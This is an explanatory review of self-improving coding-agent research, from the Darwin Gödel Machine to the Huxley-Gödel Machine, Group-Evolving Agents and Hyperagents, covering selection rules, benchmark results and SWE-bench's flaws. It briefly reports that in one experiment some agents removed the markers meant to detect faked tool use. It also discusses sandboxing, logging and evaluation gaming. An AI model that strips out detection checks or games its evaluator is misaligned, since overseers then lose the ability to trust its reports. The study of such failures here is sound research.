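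The archive starts with one agent, which is a language model with two tools. The first tool runs shell commands. The second views, creates and edits files, but it can only display or overwrite a file as a whole. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent this basic on purpose, so that any improvement would be easy to see. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive at random, with weights that depend on its score and its number of children.
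2. Pick something for it to fix, usually a task that it failed.
3. Give the parent's code and the record of the failure to a separate model, OpenAI's o1, which proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a software issue.
4. Have the parent carry out the proposal in its own code. The result is the child.
5. Test the child on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, test it on another 140, for a total of 200.
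6. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, whatever its score. Otherwise discard it.

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. They ran two iterations in parallel on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot. The test stages were smaller on Polyglot, where each agent was tested on 10 tasks and, if it solved more than 40% of them, on 50 more.

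*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), a re-analysis of the project's public logs, describes the rule for the second step. On SWE-bench, the system first considers three goals in order, all written in advance by its designers, and chooses each with probability 0.25 if it applies and no earlier one was chosen. The first is to stop submitting empty patches, which applies if at least 10% of the parent's attempts ended that way. The second, which always applies, is to cope with the randomness of the model's output. The third is to stay within the model's context limit, which applies if the parent has exceeded it. If the system chooses none of these, it draws one of the parent's unsolved tasks at random. It therefore starts from an unsolved task in 42% to 75% of cases, depending on the parent's other problems. On Polyglot, it always starts from an unsolved task.

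In the third step, o1 receives the hidden tests for the failed task and their results. This could let answers leak into the agent's code, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hard-coding solutions would be an easy way to score well. But o1 is prompted for an improvement that is not specific to any issue or project, and the coding agent receives only the resulting proposal. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and modifications and found no sign of memorised tests.

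The agents cannot modify the archive or the rule that selects parents, because both sit outside the code that the agents edit. Zhang and colleagues leave allowing such modifications to future work. A separate model, o1, chooses what to improve, so "self-improvement" here mostly means that an agent edits its own code to implement o1's suggestions.

### How the selection rule weighs score against exploration

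An agent's weight in the draw for parents is

w = σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c),

where s is its score as a fraction between 0 and 1 and c is the number of its children that can still edit code. ShinkaEvolve's second rule, published a few months later, has the same form and the same function σ, but measures scores from the archive's median instead of a fixed 0.5.

Take an invented archive of three agents:

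| Score | Working children | σ(10(s − 0.5)) | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 22% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 58% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 20% |

If none of them had children, the chances would be 61%, 33% and 6%. The leader's nine children reduce its weight to about that of a childless agent with less than half its score, so the agent at 40% becomes the most likely parent. No agent's weight reaches zero. Even an agent that solved nothing would have a weight of 0.0067 before its first child.

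Because c counts only working children, a parent's weight does not fall even if its edits repeatedly break its own code. ShinkaEvolve counts every child, whether or not it works.

The fixed midpoint suits a run that climbs from 20% to 50%, where, if neither has children, an agent at 50% has about ten times the selection weight of one at 20%. It would work less well with a stronger model. Agents at 80% and 90% would have σ values of 0.953 and 0.982, so selection between them would depend almost entirely on how many children each had.

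### Results on SWE-bench and Polyglot

On the 200-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the initial agent solved 40 tasks (20.0%) and the best agent found solved 100 (50.0%). On the 50-task subset of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then tested the initial and best agents on the whole of Polyglot, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

They also compared the best agent with agents that people had built. OpenHands was then the best open-source entry on SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark's team had checked. Using the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. The search had therefore started from a deliberately poor agent and produced one roughly as good as a strong agent designed by people. On Polyglot, the best agent far surpassed Aider, a popular coding agent whose developers use that benchmark to test it.

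Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents, but the search later found better agents among their descendants. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that collaborated on the project, credits such weaker ancestors with features that led to later breakthroughs. They look like the stepping stones that Lehman and Stanley described, but two dips in one lineage are suggestive evidence at best. The search scored each agent only once, and with 60 tasks, each task is worth 1.7 percentage points, so a small dip may be bad luck rather than a real loss of ability.

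A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 in model usage fees. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost around $350, compared with $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks, which used a cheaper model. This expense explains why the search tests agents in stages, and presumably why Zhang and colleagues repeated only the Polyglot run.

### What the edits changed

The language model stayed fixed, so all the improvement came from changes to the harness, much of it from fairly ordinary repairs to the two original tools.

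One edit allowed the agent to view a range of lines instead of an entire file. The original editing command overwrote whole files, so correcting one line of a long file meant writing out every line again, with a chance of error on each. Another edit replaced this command with one that substitutes new text for a given piece of text. The new command makes no change if the given text is missing or occurs more than once, so the agent cannot silently change the wrong place.

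Other edits changed the agent's workflow. After one edit, the agent checks its patch before submitting it. If the patch is empty or modifies only test files, the agent restores the original code and tries again, up to three attempts in all. Later versions produce several candidate solutions, use a language model to choose among them, and consider earlier attempts when writing new ones.

The patch check also shows how closely an edit can fit the tasks used to test the agent. In the code that Zhang and colleagues print, a file counts as a test file if its path begins with "tests/" or "test_", or ends with "_test.py". That works for the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level folder and supply all 60 tasks in the first two test stages. The astronomy package Astropy keeps most of its tests in subfolders, so the check would count those as source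 code. The edit is sensible and contains no answers, but it is less general than its description suggests.

People who build coding agents already knew these ideas. The search found a useful combination of them and implemented it in working code, without a person choosing which to try.

### Transfer to other models, benchmarks and languages

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the edits only exploited quirks of one model or one set of tasks. They swapped in other language models and tried each evolved agent on the other benchmark. Edits that relied on such quirks should have stopped helping when the model or tasks changed.

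| Agent evolved on | What changed in the test | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Model: o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench | Benchmark: Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Benchmark: SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

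In the second row, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor when both used the initial harness, but it solved three times as many tasks with the evolved one. The model was evidently capable of much more than it could do with the original tools. However, the SWE-bench tests with other models reused the 200 tasks from the search, so they test whether the harness transfers to other models but not whether it transfers to new tasks.

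The cross-benchmark results are better evidence because neither search used the other benchmark's tasks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker, with a gain of 4.5 points.

The two middle rows give little support to Zhang and colleagues' view that all these results are evidence of general improvement. The Polyglot agent had more than doubled the score of o3-mini, the model used to test agents in that search, but it gained only 1.3 and 1.2 points with the two Claude models. Perhaps o3-mini handled the initial tools badly and the Claude models did not, so edits that fixed this problem did little for the Claude models.

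In the test across programming languages, the search used only Polyglot's Python tasks. The resulting agent did about as well on the other languages as an agent from a search that used all the languages, and much better than the initial agent or Aider. That makes sense if the edits concern how the agent views and changes files, which is much the same in any language.

### The fixed-editor and no-archive baselines

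A language model might have produced the same rise to 50.0% under a simpler procedure, without self-modification or the archive. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran the search twice more on each benchmark, removing one of these components each time.

In the fixed-editor baseline, the archive and parent selection work as before, but the initial agent writes every modification. A parent with better editing tools can pass them on to its child, but the initial agent doesn't use them to write that child. This follows the design of Automated Design of Agentic Systems, whose meta-agent also stays fixed.

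In the no-archive baseline, agents modify themselves, but the search keeps only the latest child that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

| Version | Who edits the parent | Where parents come from | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The parent | The archive | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed editor | The initial agent | The archive | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
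| No archive | The parent | The latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The fixed-editor result is a reasonable measure of what self-modification added, which was 11 points on SWE-bench (22 of 200 tasks) and 10 points on Polyglot (5 of 50 tasks). The search with the fixed editor still gained about 19 of the full system's 30 points of improvement on SWE-bench.

The no-archive result is harder to interpret because this version removes more than the archive. It also stops selecting on score, so a bad edit stays in the lineage until a later edit happens to repair it. In the depot example, this would mean replacing the program that scores 82 with whichever program ran next. On Polyglot, the no-archive version ended at the same score as the initial agent. The 27-point gap on SWE-bench shows that accepting every working change is a poor strategy, but not that an archive beats keeping only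 the best agent. The evidence on that question comes from a greedy variant and from 2026 re-analyses of the logs.

Each baseline run on SWE-bench cost about $10,000, less than half as much as a run of the full system. This is probably partly because testing of broken child agents stops after ten tasks, and the baselines produced more of them. Zhang and colleagues do not report how a baseline would have done with another $12,000.

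### Limits of the experiments

Zhang and colleagues ran each version only once on SWE-bench, so nobody knows how much of the 11-point difference would recur. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That spread is fairly small compared with the 10-point lead over the fixed editor, but they report no repeat runs of the baselines.

The headline scores come from tasks used in the search. The best agent is the highest scorer of about 40 that worked, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Its edits also came partly from failures on those same tasks. On Polyglot, the evolved agent gained 24.0 points on the 50-task subset used in the search, but 16.5 on the full benchmark. The subset was not noticeably easier, since the initial agent scored almost the same on both. The full benchmark includes the search tasks, so the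 gain on unseen tasks alone was probably smaller still. There is no such comparison for the 300 SWE-bench tasks outside the subset. Luck should matter less with SWE-bench's 200 search tasks than with Polyglot's 50, but the 50.0% is still best read as a score on tasks used in the search.

The 200 tasks also covered few projects. SWE-bench Verified draws on 12, but these tasks all come from Django, Sphinx and Astropy, with about three quarters from Django alone.

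Finally, the results depend on the models used. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the modifications in both experiments. A newer model may need less help from its harness, or may make better use of it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could eventually rewrite their own model's training script, but they did not try this.

Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes and kept a record of each change. From this record they noticed that, in a separate experiment on faked tool use, some agents had removed the markers meant to detect it. They also published the code and the model logs from the main experiments.

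### SWE-bench Verified since 2026

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because human reviewers had filtered it, supposedly leaving only solvable tasks. OpenAI, which had organised that review in 2024, stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to models having seen the tasks in training.

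To check the tests, engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour not specified in the issue. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark.

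To test whether models had seen the tasks in training, OpenAI had one model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. In some cases, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task. OpenAI illustrates the problem with four tasks, three from Django and one from Astropy, all of which are in the Darwin Gödel Machine's 200-task subset.

Other work supports this. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models a few parts of each issue, without the code, and had experts judge whether the answers contained details missing from the prompt. Every model they tested gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks. They then disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewording the issues, without changing what the code did. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.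 The same disguise did not lower success rates on tasks created after the models' release, so the earlier drop probably came from removing familiar cues, not from making the tasks harder.

A patch that passes the tests may also not be good enough to merge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers of three of the projects, including Sphinx, to review patches that had passed, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of them.

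Anthropic still reported SWE-bench Verified results for Claude Opus 4.7 but, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), screened out problems that showed signs of memorisation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, after an earlier estimate that only 5 to 10% of the tasks contained errors.

The 50.0% is therefore not an estimate of how many real software issues the evolved agent could resolve. Faulty tests lower the score and memorised solutions raise it, but no one has measured either effect for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these 200 tasks. OpenAI and Chen and colleagues checked only newer models for memorised tasks. Still, SWE-bench had been public since 2023, and Zhang and colleagues thought it had probably been in the models' training data.

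The comparisons are more reliable. The initial agent, the evolved agent and both baselines used the same model on the same tasks, so they all had access to whatever it had memorized. Every agent fails a task that no correct solution can pass, so such tasks, if anything, make the differences look smaller. Memorization could still have inflated the gain. A model that has partly memorized a fix may fail to apply it with a tool that rewrites whole files but succeed with one that replaces a single line. In that case, part of the improvement on SWE-bench would come from better use of memorized answers, which would help little on new code. The rise from 14.2% to 28.9% on Polyglot is less open to this objection, since Polyglot is less well known and the agent had evolved without any of its tasks.

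## Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 to 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high benchmark scores, and each parent usually works from the record of one of its own failures. OpenAI's o1 decides what to change, following a prompt that no agent can edit. Researchers have since revised each of these choices. Most still keep an archive of coding agents, change the harness but not the model's weights, and use a benchmark as the evaluator.

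### Choosing parents by their descendants

The next modification of an agent that scores well on coding tasks may still be poor. In October 2025 a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia proposed judging a possible parent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants, instead of by its own score. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that some high scorers have descendants that never improve, while some mediocre agents start a successful line.

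The quantity they would like to know is an agent's clade-level metaproductivity,

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)],

where U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. The maximum covers agent a and every descendant it will have when the search ends, and E averages over the ways the search might continue from the present archive. Wang and colleagues prove that a search with exact knowledge of this quantity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that the Gödel machine's proofs cost nothing, and that each modification uses one unit of budget. A real search cannot know the exact value, because it depends on agents that do not exist yet.

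The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's potential for self-improvement from its existing descendants, by dividing the number of tests passed in the clade by the number of tests run there. This gives an average over the clade, whereas the potential is defined by the clade's best member. To bring the estimate closer to that definition, the system runs more tests on agents that have done well so far, which gives them more weight in the average.

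In an invented example, agent A has a long prompt full of advice, and agent B has a new testing tool that it still uses clumsily. Both have two children, and each of the six agents is tested on 20 tasks.

| Agent | Own result | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (60%) | 9 | 10 | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| B | 9 (45%) | 13 | 14 | 36 of 60 (60%) |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula makes A almost twice as likely as B to be the next parent, because A has the higher score and both have two working children. The clade results favour B, whose children have learned to use the tool.

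The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to modify. For each agent it draws a random number from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f)), where s and f are the numbers of tests passed and failed in the agent's clade, and it modifies the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few tests in its clade has a wide spread of possible draws, so it has a fair chance of selection even if its estimate is not the highest. The setting τ starts at 1 and grows as the budget runs down, which narrows the spread. At τ = 1, B draws the higher number about four times in five, whereas A would do so about as often if the draws used only the two agents' own results.

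B is still not the most likely parent in its family, because its second child has a higher estimate, at 70%. Whenever an agent's clade average exceeds its own score, at least one of its children has an even higher clade average. The estimate therefore tends to draw the search deeper into a promising branch rather than back to the ancestor that started it. For a new agent without children, the estimate is based only on the agent's own score. It would not raise the parcel depot's lookup program above its score of 61 until the search had chosen that program as a parent at least once.

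Wang and colleagues also separated testing from modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new child on at least ten tasks straight away, whereas their system assigns one task at a time. It creates a new agent only when N^0.6 is at least the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of tests so far. With 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents. An agent that fails its first few tasks gets few further tests.

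To check their premise, Wang and colleagues took finished search trees and compared the value that guided each search with the best score later reached among an agent's descendants. The correlation for the Darwin Gödel Machine's guide was 0.285 on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 0.383 on Polyglot, compared with 0.778 and 0.626 for the clade estimate. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlations are closer, at 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's guide and 0.512 for the clade estimate. The clade estimate also draws on more information because it uses descendants' results, although Wang and colleagues removed the branch containing the best descendant before calculating it. The data points also overlap, because an agent's descendants are its parent's descendants too. An agent's own score seems fairly clearly to be a weak guide,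 but how much better the clade estimate is remains less certain.

Each method in the main comparison started from the same initial agent and was allowed 800 tests. One of the methods was the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system in which an agent also edits its own codebase.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
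| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. It also cut computer time 2.4-fold on SWE-bench and 6.9-fold on Polyglot, but this is weak evidence that it chooses parents better. All methods were allowed the same number of tests, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine leaves fewer processors idle because it starts a new edit or test whenever one is free.

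In a longer run, with GPT-5 mini and 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the best agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested it on the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that are not among the 93 shared with Verified. It solved 40.1% of them, against 34.8% for its initial ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent. All three used GPT-5 mini. The gain over the ancestor is evidence that the agent improved on new tasks. The claim of "human-level" design rests on a lead of one task over SWE-agent, which shows only that the two performed about equally.

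### Sharing discoveries between branches

In a tree-shaped archive, an agent inherits only from its own ancestors. If one branch develops a better search tool and another a better way to check patches, no agent has both until one branch rediscovers what the other found. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets parents pool their experience instead.

Their system picks two parents at a time, and it prefers agents that score well on an unusual set of tasks. The distance between agents i and j is

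d(i, j) = 1 − nᵢⱼ / √(nᵢ · nⱼ),

where nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of tasks that each solves and nᵢⱼ is the number that both solve. Two agents that each solve 30 tasks, 24 of them the same, are at distance 0.2. An agent's novelty is its average distance to its four nearest neighbours, much like the sparseness in novelty search. The behaviour here is a list of solved tasks, which is close to a score profile in FunSearch. The two agents with the highest values of

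score × √novelty

become the parents. An agent at 60% with a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.12, and an agent at 40% with a novelty of 0.16 gets 0.16, so the weaker one ranks higher. Weng and colleagues intend novelty as a mild bias, and the square root does dampen it, but how mild it is depends on how far the archive's agents differ in each respect.

Only the top two agents can become parents in a given round, with no random draw, whereas every agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive has some chance.

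For each parent, the system collects the changes made to its code so far, its attempt at one randomly chosen task it had not solved, the log of that attempt and the result. The system pools this material from both parents. For each parent, the o1 model analyses the whole pool and writes instructions for changing that parent's workflow, tools or prompts. Each parent then produces one child, which enters the archive if it runs and can still write code.

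Weng and colleagues compared this method with their own implementation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran for twice as many iterations so that both produced the same number of agents. The best agent from this method scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for the best from the Darwin Gödel Machine. A full run of either method cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

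The group-evolving agents started at 20.0% and 38.2%, but better harnesses probably explain only part of their improvement. Both methods switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the SWE-bench run and the last half of the Polyglot run. The two methods' best agents were also probably tested on different sets of SWE-bench tasks, unless their scores are averages over repeated tests. A score of 71.0% fits 355 of 500 tasks but no whole number out of 60, while 56.7% fits 34 of 60 but no whole number out of 500. The Polyglot gap is easier to trust, since 88.3% and 68.3% correspond to 53 and 41 tasks out of 60.

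Sharing seems to spread useful tools. Weng and colleagues identified nine tool-level changes that drove improvement on SWE-bench. The best group-evolving agent had eight of them, five of which came from different parent agents. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine had five. Other branches of its tree had found the missing four, one as early as iteration 9, but that agent's lineage never acquired them.

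The same data suggest that sharing makes the leading agents more alike. Weng and colleagues counted the earlier agents that had contributed to each top agent:

| Agents counted | Darwin Gödel Machine | Group-Evolving Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent | 9 ancestors | 17 ancestors |
| Best three together | 13 | 17 |
| Best five together | 16 | 18 |

They interpret the best group-evolving agent's 17 ancestors, against 9 for the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent, as a sign that sharing combines more discoveries, though the count is higher partly because two parents contribute to every child. The best five group-evolving agents together drew on only one more ancestor than the best agent alone, while in the Darwin Gödel Machine the number rose from 9 to 16. The three best group-evolving agents also share their three largest improvements. So the archive may keep its variety among weaker agents,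 but the best agents have largely converged on one design. That helps if the design is good, but leaves fewer strong alternatives if it is a local optimum.

A repair test suggests that sharing also helps agents recover from bugs. Weng and colleagues inserted bugs into agents' code and counted the iterations until the agent worked again. Over five trials, repair took an average of 1.4 iterations with sharing and 5.0 without. With sharing, the faulty agent worked alongside a sound one from its original parent group that it could compare itself with.

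The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) routinely uses its archive to compare attempts at tasks. The editing agent sees either its own attempts at two tasks, to reveal a recurring fault, or another lineage's attempt at a task it failed. With the same 200 tests, the best agent reached 93.2% on Polyglot, against 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The result fell to 74.6% without the comparison between lineages, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few independent runs.

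### Making the improver editable

All these systems share the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that a better coder is also better at modifying itself. This assumption does not help when the task is not coding. *Hyperagents* (March 2026) gives poetry as an example, since writing better poems does not make an agent better at editing its own code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a second problem outside coding. The prompt that generates its proposals asks for a plan to improve the agent's coding ability, and includes a software issue, the agent's patch and the results of hidden tests. None of these inputs exist for an agent that reviews research papers. The search cannot change the prompt, so people have to rewrite it for each new domain.

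A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work that the evaluator scores, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, including its own code. A child program can therefore inherit a better way of making improvements as well as a better way of doing the task. Both agents start out very simple. The initial task agent makes a single call to a language model. The initial meta agent receives the location of the code and of earlier evaluation results, the number of iterations left, and little more instruction than to modify any part of the codebase.

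Parent selection uses the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula but replaces the fixed midpoint of 0.5 with the average of the three best scores in the archive. This gives better agents a clearer advantage when scores are high. If the top three agents score 90%, 85% and 80% and have no children, the 90% agent is about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as the 80% agent.

On Polyglot, the system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although it has no components designed specifically for coding. Its median score on the full benchmark over five runs rose from 0.084 to 0.267. In the earlier work, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 0.142 to 0.307.

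The more important experiment combined two other domains in a single search of 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent reads a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference and predicts whether the conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The agent wrote rewards for walking forward during the search, and for raising the torso as high as possible in the held-out test. The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the paper reports them.

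| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
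| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The initial agent scored 0.0 in paper review because its answers were not in the required format, so the rise to 0.710 overstates how much better it became at judging papers. Always giving the more common of the two answers would score at least 0.5. The lead over the existing reviewer, which scored 0.630, is a better measure of progress. That lead is eight papers out of 100, and the full system's confidence interval extends below 0.630.

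The format problem also affects the comparisons, because a median of 0.0 means that at least three of the five runs ended with an agent that still scored nothing. The paper review results for the versions with a fixed meta agent or without an archive therefore mainly reflect how often a search overcame the format problem. The robot results are more informative, because the weaker versions did produce working solutions and the full system still beat both significantly. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine's own experiment, however, the version without an archive also stops selecting on score, so the missing archive may not be the main reason for its poor result.

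The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine came close to the full system in both domains, and the difference was not statistically significant. The editable meta agent clearly made the hand adaptation unnecessary, however. On the robot test, the hand-adapted system often stopped at rewards that made the robot stand tall, a local optimum, while the full system almost always found rewards that made it jump.

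### Whether the ability to improve carries over

*Hyperagents* also tested whether the meta agents from those runs had learned anything useful beyond papers and robots. The meta agents were frozen and then used to improve agents for the new task of grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. After 50 iterations, the median gain in test score was 0.630, compared with 0.0 for both the initial meta agent and agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine.

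Transferring only the hyperagent's meta agent produced a gain of 0.620, while transferring only its task agent produced a gain of 0.100. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the procedure for making changes, not from task code that happened to be useful for grading.

The transferred programs had acquired ways of keeping track of the search. One recorded scores across generations and calculated whether they were rising, and another kept written notes. According to the notes from one run, a version had begun to accept 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52% because of an overcorrection in the previous round. The notes also included stricter grounds for rejection. Neither way of tracking the search is specific to paper review.

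Some of the 0.630 again comes from learning to answer in the right format. The head start also seems to shrink with time. In a 200-iteration search where the meta agents could keep changing, runs reached 0.640 from a transferred hyperagent and 0.610 from the initial one, which is not a significant difference. The results support a transferable skill at improving agents but, as the paper acknowledges, not the self-accelerating progress that it names as its long-term motivation.

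### What stays outside the agents' reach

Hyperagents can change their prompts, tools, memory, control flow and number of model calls. They cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the total number of iterations. Parent selection was fixed in the main experiments but editable in a preliminary one. These limits are meant to improve safety, prevent evaluation gaming and keep runs comparable.

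The agents' code ran in containers with limited resources and no general internet access. The researchers logged every prompt, tool call and code change, and kept the test tasks away from both parts of the hyperagent. They note that this separation prevents direct leakage of test answers but does not stop an agent from gaming the training score. They also warn that self-modifying systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that safeguards like theirs may become strained as the systems grow more capable. They list editable evaluation protocols as future work, though these would remove one of the limits they set to prevent gaming.

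The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer agent together with the coding agent, according to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026). The reviewer supplies a signal on each Polyglot task before the full evaluation. To the extent that this signal decides which agents survive, the system evaluates its own improvement. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI as a system that improves its exploration policy in simulations that replay earlier discoveries and leaves the coding agent unchanged.

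AIDE² keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (October 2026). The paper itself proposes scoring code edits before running them.

| System | What the search can edit | How it chooses parents | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, but not the prompt that proposes changes | Random draw, favouring high scores and few working children | Benchmark tests |
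| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Random draw, favouring agents whose whole clade does well | Benchmark tests |
| Group-Evolving Agents | The agent's code, with experience from two parents | The top two by score × √novelty | Benchmark tests |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's code, with evidence from several tasks or lineages | As in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but a comparison between lineages can redirect the edit to the weaker agent | Benchmark tests |
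| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Random draw, favouring high scores relative to the top three and few working children | Benchmark tests, past human decisions and grades, or a robot simulator |

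## How much of the gain comes from the archive: re-examinations in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent reached 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 23.0% for the version without an archive. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that open-ended exploration helps. But the best score in a search can rise in at least three ways, only one of which requires an archive.

Suppose the parcel depot's best program climbs from 70 to 97 over fifty rounds. One explanation is directed editing, in which the language model works out why a parcel was misrouted and fixes the program, so most edits help. Another is selection. Even if the edits did harm as often as good, the score could still rise because the search keeps building on the programs that happened to do well. A third is diversity. The program that scored 97 may have been developed from a weaker one, like the lookup program at 61,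 which a search that always starts from the leader would not have used.

Directed editing, selection and diversity can all contribute in the same run, but they lead to different predictions. If most of the gain comes from directed editing, a search that accepts every working edit should also improve. If most of it comes from selection, a greedy search, which always modifies the current best candidate, should do roughly as well as a search with an archive. If most of it comes from diversity, the greedy search should do much worse. Comparison with a no-archive baseline cannot separate the effects of selection and diversity, because that baseline removes both.

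### The greedy variant

Zhang and colleagues report in an appendix that they ran a greedy version. It always chooses the highest-scoring agent as the parent, as the earlier Self-Improving Coding Agent did.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The greedy version recovers 16.7 of the 27 points that separate the full system from the no-archive baseline on SWE-bench, and 16 of 24 on Polyglot. These figures suggest that about two thirds of the archive's apparent contribution comes simply from selecting on score. The rest is 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 points (four of 50 tasks) on Polyglot.

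Zhang and colleagues do not say how many greedy runs they made. The score of 39.7% does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 60 or 200, so it could be an average over several runs, or the result of a single run with one task missing (79 of 199, for instance). The only repeats they describe are the three Polyglot runs of the full system.

The remaining gap could also come from noisy scores rather than stepping stones. The search scores each agent once, on a limited number of tasks. Suppose an agent that would typically solve 21 of 60 tasks gets lucky and solves 25. A greedy search will keep modifying it until some child beats 25, and will ignore a better agent that happened to score 24. A rule that spreads its choices over several high scorers avoids this problem, even if weak agents never have strong descendants. Retesting the leader before each round would make the greedy search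 a stronger baseline.

### Whether edits repair the failures that prompted them

A re-analysis by He, a single-author preprint of October 2026, tests directed editing on the public logs of six runs. The test relies on how the Darwin Gödel Machine, when it starts from a failed task, picks that task at random from those the parent failed. If the choice of failure made no difference to the edit, the child would be no more likely to solve that task than any of the parent's other failures. For example, if the parent failed 30 tasks and the child solves three of them, the task shown would have a one in ten chance of being among the three. Adding up these chances over all the modifications gives the number of shown tasks that undirected edits would be expected to repair.

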